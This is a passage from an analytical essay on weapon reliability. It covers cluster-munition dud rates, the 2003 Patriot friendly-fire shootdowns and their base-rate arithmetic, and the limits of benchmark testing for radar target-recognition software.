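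Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a dud. Some manufacturers and governments quote a "hazardous dud rate", which counts only duds with an armed fuze. For the M85, King and colleagues found claims of a 0.06 per cent hazardous dud rate and of a failure rate below 1 per cent. Out of 100,000 submunitions, the first would mean 60 hazardous duds and the second fewer than 1,000 failures, while the rate found in Lebanon would mean about 10,000. Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* calls the term misleading and dangerous. Tests support this objection by showing that rough handling can arm an unarmed M85 and then set it off.

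Governments could have collected their own field data. *Out of Balance* (2011), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, accuses the United Kingdom of collecting none while its officials dismissed other people's figures as unproven. Article 36 and Norwegian People's Aid both opposed cluster munitions, but anyone can check the count at the three Lebanese sites against the photographs and shell parts.

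### The case for using them

A commander may know roughly where enemy guns or vehicles are, but not exactly. Six rockets carrying M77 submunitions can scatter 3,864 of them over a one-kilometre radius, even at night and in bad weather. An Army official told GAO that these weapons kept combat deaths down in 1991 by destroying targets quickly. The Army credited them with saving many American lives, which is plausible, although GAO reports no estimate of how many. The same official conceded that ignoring the duds had increased the danger to American troops, and some units stopped advancing for fear of the duds.

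Civilians return to live on ground where duds remain. Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon* describes duds in houses, streets and gardens, and on roofs. In April 2007, eight months after the war, a buried M85 submunition killed a woman working in her garden in the village of Aynata. Even a low dud rate can leave many duds. Media reports suggested that Israel had fired about four million submunitions of all types, and a dud rate of 1 per cent would have left 40,000 unexploded.

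The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which most of the world's governments adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans nearly all such weapons whatever their dud rate. Some countries have since given more weight to the military argument. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re Release* reports that Lithuania gave notice of its withdrawal in September 2024. It also rejects the claim that any submunition can achieve a 1 per cent dud rate in combat.

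### The American 1 per cent rule

The United States did not join the convention. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates instead ordered that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster weapons that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded across the range of conditions they were meant for. The limit applied to submunitions "after arming", so it was open to the same objection as the hazardous dud rate.

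The Army had wanted a dud rate below 1 per cent for a guided version of the M77's rocket, but early tests gave rates between 1.2 and 7.6 per cent, depending on the range. According to a Department of Defense report, the Pentagon's requirements council accepted a limit in November 2003 of 2 per cent for hazardous duds at ranges of 20 to 60 km, and 4 per cent at shorter and longer ranges. The Army later developed a warhead with no submunitions and approved it for full production in April 2015. DOT&E found that the warhead met the Army's requirements for effectiveness in 10 of 12 missions in its first operational tests. It can therefore replace submunitions against many targets, though the tests don't show that it can replace them against all.

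In November 2017, a year before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced Gates's policy. The new policy let senior commanders continue to approve the use of existing stocks until better weapons replaced them, but set no date for the replacement. New cluster weapons had to meet the 1 per cent limit or have features that made their duds less dangerous.

Congress separately restricts the transfer of cluster weapons with a dud rate above 1 per cent to other countries. When the Pentagon was considering cluster artillery shells for Ukraine in the summer of 2023, it said it would choose variants with a rate below 2.35 per cent. Defense Daily reported that even these would need a waiver, and the Biden administration sent them that July. A common American 155 mm shell carries 88 submunitions, so a thousand such shells would leave about 2,070 duds at a rate of 2.35 per cent,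 or more than 9,000 if the submunitions failed as often as the M85 did at the three sites in Lebanon.

As of 2026, the United States has not joined the convention. The 2017 policy has no expiry date, so American commanders may still use submunitions that the 2008 rule would have retired in 2018, unless a later order has withdrawn the policy.

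## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Mark 14 and the M85 did not work as expected, but their crews had chosen the targets themselves. The Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, also has software that classifies whatever its radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

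Patriot performed well by the usual measures. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable.

### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. When the radar follows an object, the computer classifies it, for example as a ballistic missile or as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal.

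The signal is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq all used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4. A Mode 4 reply would have stopped the computer from classifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A missing reply is much weaker evidence than a reply, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment fails to answer just as an enemy missile does.

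Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought this mode unsuitable at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to direct each step.

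### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

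The British inquiry found several contributory causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had practised recognising generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

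The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them, which might have shown that this one was friendly. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes either, and the inquiry suspected that poor communications were part of the reason.

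Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit displays did not show. If the equipment had lost all power, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either, so the missing codes may have made no difference to this aircraft. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew had no reason to follow them because they didn't know theirs had failed.

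American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that, after an investigation, US Central Command blamed the failed IFF for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy air defence radar and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, that the pilot destroyed the battery, but Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions only a radar. Ding also quotes a pilot who complained that Patriots regularly locked on to friendly aircraft and who sounded pleased that there was one fewer radar to worry about.

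On 2 April a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

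Hawley describes the launch differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, but the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the first launcher to become ready would fire by itself. Hawley calls this tantamount to an order to engage, so the two accounts may describe the same order.

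He attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. Hawley says the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

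### What the Army already knew

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq. It said many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Testers had also discovered before the war that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Ding reports that the Army neither corrected this fault nor covered it in operator training.

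Hawley had given a more general warning in a 1992 paper, which reviewed research on how people supervise automated systems and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. Anecdotal reports from the 1991 war described near misses with friendly aircraft, and some later operational tests produced incidents like those of 2003. The Army nevertheless reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991. One of the Army's own investigators later told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

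Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon, the main contractor, left most feedback and evaluation until development was nearly complete, when it was too late to change the basic design. Crews then had to cope with the remaining problems. Ding's account is better at explaining why faults were discovered late than at explaining the board's puzzle, which concerned a fault that exercises had revealed many times.

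### Four thousand friendly aircraft for every missile

Patriot crews were looking for missiles that were extremely rare compared with friendly aircraft. In about 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while the crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is about 4,600 sorties per missile, a ratio the Defense Science Board gives as 4,000 to 1.

Suppose the system flags every enemy missile, and also wrongly flags one friendly aircraft in 1,000. For each missile there are 4,000 friendly aircraft, so there are four false flags for every correct one:

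share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + 4,000 × 0.001) = 1/5

The system would still have a very good test score. It would correctly classify 99.9 per cent of everything it examined, but a crew that fired at every flag would be shooting at a friendly aircraft four times out of five. Here is the same calculation with the board's full totals and different false positive rates:

| Friendly aircraft wrongly flagged | False flags in 41,000 sorties | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
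|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

The board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedure would be necessary under heavy missile attack, and the base rate supports that view. If there were as many enemy missiles as friendly aircraft, and the system wrongly flagged one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile, its missile warnings would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Crews who trained for such attacks could reasonably learn to trust it. The same software, with the same false positive rate, would deserve far less trust in Iraq, where friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

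The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a class with an even lower base rate. No genuine anti-radiation missile appears in the board's summary. If Iraq fired none at the Patriots, every such classification was false, however good the classifier was.

The actual false positive rate is unknown. Patriot crews fired at two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties, but they did not fire at every false alarm. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming threats. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, while Ding counts three among 12 by including the F-16, which no Patriot fired at.

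The rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity for error. With about 60 batteries in the region, the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each of the 41,000 flights had passed every battery once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. The two shootdowns, which killed three airmen, would then amount to fewer than one per million observations, which would meet the limit that American forces set for rounds escaping from a training range.

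At the board's ratio, 99 flags in 100 would be right only if the system wrongly flagged no more than about one friendly aircraft in 400,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate from tests alone, testers would need about 1.2 million friendly tracks without a false flag.

A second opinion can reduce the number of tests needed, but only if it is independent. Suppose two batteries each wrongly flag one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same friendly aircraft one time in a million, and a flag they agree on will be right 99.6 per cent of the time. If the same interference causes both errors, a flag they agree on is still right only one time in five. The operators who shot down the F/A-18 took agreement between batteries as confirmation. Bombs given the same wrong coordinates also have errors that are not independent.

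Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have provided an independent check. If one friendly aircraft in 50 flies like a missile at some point, one in 20 fails to answer an IFF query, and the two are unrelated, then one aircraft in 1,000 will do both. If one in five fails to answer, the false positive rate rises to one in 250. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, there would then be 16 false flags for each correct one.

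### When the interceptor works

A higher single-shot kill probability normally helps a battery protect people, but it also makes the battery more likely to destroy any friendly aircraft it has misidentified. Suppose crews in Iraq had fired once at each of the 50 flags in the second row of the table. With a kill probability of 50 per cent, they would have destroyed about 5 missiles and 21 friendly aircraft. With 90 per cent, they would have destroyed about 8 missiles and 37 friendly aircraft. Firing two interceptors at each target has a similar effect to raising the kill probability.

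The F/A-18 shootdown is an extreme case, because the interceptor was fired at a target that did not exist and its seeker then guided it into a real aircraft. A less capable missile might have missed.

Crews couldn't simply hold their fire, because commanders feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads. In 1991 a Patriot battery had failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. How often a flag needs to be right before a crew should fire depends on how much harm a real missile would do and whether the crew can wait a few more seconds for the track to change.

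### More control for the crews

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft and better links between air defence systems. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended an IFF check with a controlling authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These two measures would have given the Tornado's crew a chance to discover the fault before they approached the battery.

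Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time and information with which to overrule the system. The F/A-18 shootdown partly supports him. Commanders had added a human check after the first shootdown, but the officer responsible for it set off the launch by accident. Hawley thinks people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within a minute. He describes an automated system with an inadequately trained crew as fully automated in practice.

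After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. Hawley points out that getting permission to fire often takes longer than an incoming ballistic missile allows, and that luckily no more missiles came. He still favours a high level of automation against mass attacks, because these could overwhelm human operators.

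### Rules that people could read

Engineers had written Patriot's classification criteria, so investigators could compare them with the Tornado's flight. They found that the criteria were too broad for a war against Iraq, and the obvious remedy was to narrow them. With narrower criteria, the computer might have missed a type of missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but planners could have weighed that risk before the war. A learned classifier has no written criteria to narrow, so its developers would have to retrain it and test it again.

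The crew at the console got little benefit from this. They saw a symbol and had a minute to act on it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that control over an autonomous system depends partly on the operator's ability to predict how it will behave, including the conditions under which it will fail. The Tornado's descent was such a condition. Testers knew about the danger, but the crew's training had not covered it, so the system was nearly as opaque to them as one that nobody could interpret.

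A staff officer could have seen that false positives would be a problem without reading the rules, by doing the arithmetic above with the number of planned flights and a rough false positive rate. This supports relying on test records, provided the tests include realistic numbers of friendly aircraft and the results reach the crews. However, investigators could not have learned from a test record which criterion to change.

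Readable rules also helped less with the F/A-18. An engineer who checked one battery's criteria could easily have missed an error that arose when several radars operated close together. Ding accepts that this interaction would have been hard to foresee, unlike most of Patriot's identification problems. The summary Central Command released did not explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile, and the Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

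Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot among existing systems with autonomous functions and recommends that the military certify such systems before it awards a contract. It treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators can do little about once a weapon is in service. Certification might have caught the broad criteria, but only if the examiners had compared them with the missiles and air traffic of a particular war. The examiners would also have needed the power to delay a purchase, because the Army had known about some of Patriot's faults without correcting them. Before the Dhahran attack, specialists had understood the timing error that let the Scud through and had written a patch. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

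Ding reports that the Army upgraded Patriot's software and improved its displays after 2003, but doesn't say whether the upgrades narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley writes that the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not substantially lengthen their training. In 2017 he reported that similar incidents still occurred during operational tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the test script.

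## Test scores for target-recognition software

Investigators could read Patriot's classification criteria, but anyone who wants to know when learned software will fail must rely mostly on tests. A firing table for such software would show how often it recognises each kind of vehicle at each viewing angle, in each kind of terrain and weather. Nobody seems to have published such a table. The closest work began in the 1990s, when American military researchers collected radar images to test vehicle-recognition software.

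### The MSTAR images

Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a moving aircraft receives into a picture of the ground, by day or night and in any weather. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called MSTAR to develop software that could recognise vehicles in these pictures. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes the images the programme released to the public. The release has 17,096 pictures of targets, taken near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996.

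The researchers deliberately varied the conditions, as the howitzer's testers had varied propellant temperature and shell weight. In the standard test, the software is trained on images that the radar took at 17 degrees below the horizontal, then identifies the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Other tests use "extended operating conditions", such as a steeper angle, a turned turret or a different version of the same tank.

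Modern software classifies almost every image in the standard test correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a recent network three times and got an average score of 99.1 per cent, or about 29 mistakes in 3,203 test images.

This test is much narrower than a search for targets. Every image contains one of ten known types of vehicle, and the software only has to choose which. For eight of the types, the public images show a single vehicle, so every picture of a BTR-70 personnel carrier shows the same one. A network could do well by learning the peculiarities of these individual vehicles.

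### Steeper angles, other variants and hidden vehicles

Scores stay high when test images differ moderately from training images. The network in *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) was trained on images at 17 degrees and correctly identified more than 94 per cent of vehicles at 30 degrees. It scored 98.36 per cent on different configurations of the BMP-2 infantry vehicle and the T-72 tank. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that published methods averaged 98.15 per cent at 30 degrees but 76.32 per cent at 45.

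The drop at 45 degrees is worse than it looks because, by Wise and colleagues' counts, the public release has steep-angle images of only four of the ten vehicle types. Random guessing would be right one time in four on these images, compared with one in ten on the standard test. The result for different configurations is also limited, because the release contains more than one vehicle of only two types, the BMP-2 and the T-72.

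There is less evidence about concealment. The survey reports tests with 10 to 50 per cent of the target hidden, in steps of 10. The public images include tanks with extra fuel barrels or reactive armour, but Wise and colleagues list none behind trees or under nets, so researchers who use these images have to hide part of the vehicle by editing the picture. An enemy could also use camouflage netting that scatters radar waves, which Dudgeon (1998) mentions in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Such netting changes the vehicle's image as well as covering it.

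Editing the picture also leaves the ground around the vehicle visible, and software can learn a surprising amount from the ground.

### Recognising the field instead of the tank

Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time. Each vehicle's training and test images have much the same background, so the network could learn which ground went with which vehicle. Schumacher and colleagues had warned about this in 2004 and 2005, but researchers kept using the images as their main benchmark.

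The shortcut wasn't necessary, because a network trained on images in which Shaya had blanked out the ground around the vehicle still scored 98.5 per cent. A network trained on whole images may use either clue or both, and its score of 99 per cent doesn't show which. Shaya cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues on a classifier trained on whole images. Its score fell from 98 to 33 per cent when they removed the background, and to 27 per cent when they hid the target.

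ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the sandstone and bare-soil scenes. It correctly named 96.8 per cent of the vehicles in images of those scenes that it had not trained on, but only 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Blanking out the background in both training and testing raised the second score to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors.

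But a network that saw only the vehicle and a little ground next to it had scored 94.7 per cent in the scenes it was trained on, so most of the loss of accuracy in other scenes remained without the background. Dudgeon notes that the background affects the radar image of the target itself. This may explain part of the loss, though Shaya's experiment doesn't test this.

### Nearly ten million combinations

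These tests change one or two conditions at a time, and in war many change together. Take ten of them: the viewing angle, the terrain, the season, the distance from buildings, and the vehicle's orientation, turret position, attached equipment, load, camouflage and partial cover. If each has five levels, there are

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations

Testing every combination at one a minute would take more than 18 years. With one image per combination, the 17,096 MSTAR target images could cover at most one combination in 571. Certifying that errors are very rare would take far more images of each combination. Dudgeon calls measuring, storing and modelling such variations in combination "an onerous task indeed".

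Testers would need far fewer cases if they knew how the conditions affected one another. If each condition lowered the score by a fixed amount whatever the others were, they could start from a baseline and change one condition at a time. For ten conditions with five levels each, that takes 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 tests. If conditions interacted only in pairs, testers would have to cover 1,125 pairs of levels. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests would be enough. But it is hard to rule out harmful interactions among three or more conditions.

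The howitzer's testers could use equations of motion to calculate the combined effects of wind and air density, but there is no equivalent for a learned network. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and its partners, states that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how such a model behaves, and that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output.

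Shaya's results for the viewing angle look a little like a page from a firing table. Each row is a network trained at a single angle on the 40 civilian vehicles, and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
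| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

Shaya kept the training sets small so that the comparison would be fair. More images would probably raise the scores, so the trend is more useful than the scores themselves. Average accuracy falls as the gap between training and test angles grows, from about 58 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees to 39 per cent at 30 and 26 per cent at 45. A planner could use this as a rough rule, but it can be badly wrong in a particular case. A network trained at 30 degrees scores 71 per cent at 45, while one trained at 45 scores 41.6 per cent at 60, although the gap is 15 degrees in both cases.

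Adding training images of some vehicle types can also make a network worse at recognising others, whereas new test firings with one shell don't alter the range of another. With a 45-degree gap between training and test angles for every vehicle type, the average score was 22.4 per cent. Shaya then gave the network images at the test angle for most types but not for a few. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, because the network assigned most of their images to the types it had been trained on at that angle.

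### Models, simulation and narrower use

Nobody needs all 9,765,625 combinations, and researchers have proposed several ways to manage with fewer.

One way to estimate how well recognition software could perform is to model it mathematically. Dudgeon reviewed such models in 1998. Some represent the variation in target and background images as probability distributions and calculate how much they overlap. Others treat the radar as a noisy communication channel and calculate how much information about the target gets through. A designer could use these models to check whether two tanks look too alike for a given radar to separate, and so avoid wasted effort. The models were generally meant to find the limit of what any software could do, whereas a firing table has to describe how one particular weapon performs.

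The estimates also tended to be too favourable. Garber and Zelnio compared their predicted recognition errors for three types of aircraft with 1,512 radar returns and found the predictions "quite optimistic". Dudgeon gives one likely reason why such models underestimate false alarms. Analysts often assume normal distributions for mathematical convenience, but real backgrounds produce more extreme readings than a normal distribution predicts.

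Analysts can simulate cases too complicated to solve on paper, including those with tanks or weather that nobody has photographed. A simulated image is useful only if it contains whatever would confuse the software in a real one. Dudgeon also warned that analysts can easily slip from simulating a model of performance into running the software over large data sets, which may give no insight into situations missing from the data.

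Restricting how commanders use the software seems more promising. If a commander uses it only at one viewing angle, over one kind of terrain, in one season and well away from towns, four of the ten conditions are fixed and 15,625 combinations remain. If two more conditions turn out not to matter, 625 remain. A hundred images of each combination would make 62,500, fewer than the 97,375 that Shaya used from ATRNet-STAR. Collecting them would be a lot of work, but an armed force could do it.

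Dudgeon recommended using context in a similar way. A map can rule out vehicles that couldn't have crossed the surrounding terrain, and earlier reconnaissance can show where to look. A commander can also decide not to use the software in snow, but the enemy controls many of the remaining conditions, such as what it hangs on its tanks.

Wise and colleagues instead accepted that the training data might not match the war. In their test, the software starts with 72 images of a single T-72 and 72 of empty ground. It then goes through ten "missions" of 120 images each, adapting as it is told after every image whether a target was really there. This resembles an observer correcting artillery fire, but Wise and colleagues assume that the feedback is always right, which would not be true in war. Each adaptation also changes the classifier that the testers had scored, whereas an observer's corrections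 don't change the howitzer.

### Scores from trials and from war

*New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on the legal review of weapons, cites a 2008 report by a task force of two government science boards. The report found that target-recognition systems had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable when deployed, because developers had assessed them on unrealistically controlled data.

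An Air Force experiment had the same problem thirteen years later. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official. The software had been trained to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor looking at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. The software was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence figure was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

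The Air Force was measuring recognition and fired no weapon. Simpson gave a rough figure in a talk, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, it doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy may be the more serious finding, since an operator might use the confidence figure to decide which answers to check. Among the images that a program rates 90 per cent likely to contain a target, about nine in ten should contain one. Wise and colleagues' scoring system would have penalised the software for falling short of this.

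*AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) reports experiments in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared its soldiers with Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding objects in images and video. The soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and the software about 60 per cent. In snow, the software's figure fell below 30 per cent. The corps uses the software and had little reason to make it look bad. A full comparison would also need the soldiers' score in snow, when people make more mistakes too. Software that is less accurate than a soldier can still be useful if it searches far more images and a soldier checks what it finds.

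Those figures describe the software as it was in early 2024. NATO bought a version of the Maven system in 2025, which suggests that commanders find it useful but is not evidence that it has become better at recognising tanks in snow. There is little sign that the general problem has gone away. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, still warn that a system may do very well in clear weather but fail in fog or against camouflage, and that it is hard to tell in advance which conditions will make it fail.

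Much higher figures come from Ukraine, where some attack drones have software that steers them over the last part of their flight. The pilot usually picks a target on a video screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if jamming cuts the radio link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar (2025) gives a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent with this guidance and 10 to 20 per cent without it. On average, a unit needs nearly seven drones for each hit at a 15 per cent success rate, but fewer than two at 75 per cent.

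The rates appear to rest on reports from military users and from developers, who sell the drones, not on a published trial with a stated number of flights. Such an improvement is still plausible, because jamming often cuts a pilot's control just before impact. The figure counts successful attacks on a target that a person has already chosen, so it mainly measures delivery. The Maven and Ukrainian percentages can't be compared, and a reader who saw 60 per cent next to 80 might wrongly conclude that the drones were better at recognising tanks.

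### Choosing the measure and the test

An honest developer can choose among several figures even for a single system. Suppose a program searches 50 km² containing 100 tanks. It detects 80 of them and labels 72 as tanks and 8 as trucks. It also reports 40 tanks where there are none.

| What the developer reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detected tanks named correctly | 72 of 80 | 90% |
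| All tanks found and named correctly | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Reports that were correct | 72 of 120 | 60% |
| False alarms | 40 in 50 km² | 0.8 per km² |

A sales brochure could call the program 90 per cent accurate, but the relevant figure for a commander about to fire is 60 per cent. Developers often report false alarms per square kilometre because, as Dudgeon explains, it is hard to count how many chances the software had to raise one. Ross and Mossing (1999), who worked on the MSTAR evaluations, paid attention to how such measures were defined and to keeping the evaluation independent.

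The choice of test images can matter just as much. If a program is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow, a developer who needs an overall score of 85 per cent can get it by taking 85 per cent of the test images on clear days. Splitting a collection at random into training and test sets is a less obvious way to raise a score. Shaya points out that pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, so a random split puts near-copies of training images in the test set.

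Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, imagine an armed force that wants to buy a radar that detects small drones with at least 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer trains the software only on data from clear skies and dry ground, and an employee adjusts the data until the score is high enough. The manufacturer then refuses to explain its methods, citing trade secrets. In a hailstorm, the system gives a false warning, the commander responds too early, and the base is destroyed.

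A test score can mislead even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its software on the same 100 images, and each version is really 80 per cent accurate. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 94 per cent chance that at least one version will get 85 or more right. The company can truthfully report that version's result, although the version is no better than the rest. Shaya avoided this by choosing between versions on separate images and using each test set only once.

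Janssens and Middeldorp propose that developers register in advance how they will train and test their software, and register later updates too. That would make it harder to change the measure after seeing the results. It might also have exposed the problem in their other imagined case, where a company trained and tested its system only on fixed-wing drones and the attackers used one with rotors. Someone on the buyer's side would still have had to read the plan and think of drones with rotors.

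### When the software changes

A test score applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Retraining a network can change any of its internal weights, so the network can lose abilities unrelated to the new training. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and the new one gets 920. The new version may have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. It is better on average, but an operator who has spent months learning when not to trust the software won't expect it to fail on images like the 40 it used to get right.

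Two versions of the software can get the same score by relying on different parts of the image. Shaya repeated the MSTAR tests with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, whereas the original network was first trained on photographs. Both scored 99.1 per cent on the standard test. With the vehicles removed from the images, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent, about six points more than the original, so it had learned more from the ground. An armed force that replaced one with the other would see no change in the standard test score but could get different results in new terrain.

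New camouflage, a different season or a worn sensor can make an old test score obsolete even when the software hasn't changed. Browne and Bailey write that a system that was ready for use can later become "un-ready", and they want strict control of versions and continued monitoring. Kapusta and colleagues likewise call for repeated testing throughout a system's life.

After target-recognition software is retrained, testers don't know which results have changed, so they have to check them all. Artillery crews, by contrast, only have to measure the muzzle velocity of a new lot of propellant and can keep using the same firing table.

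A classifier is much cheaper to retest than a howitzer, because a computer can run a new version on every stored image without firing a shell. Testers can then compare its answers with the old version's, image by image. The comparison shows where the new version does worse on the stored images, but not how it will perform in conditions that nobody has photographed. The images also become less useful as a test each time developers adjust the software to improve its score on them. Armed forces that want to keep their scores up to date therefore need a steady supply of new images, some of which the developers never see.

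## The sampled accuracy of Lavender

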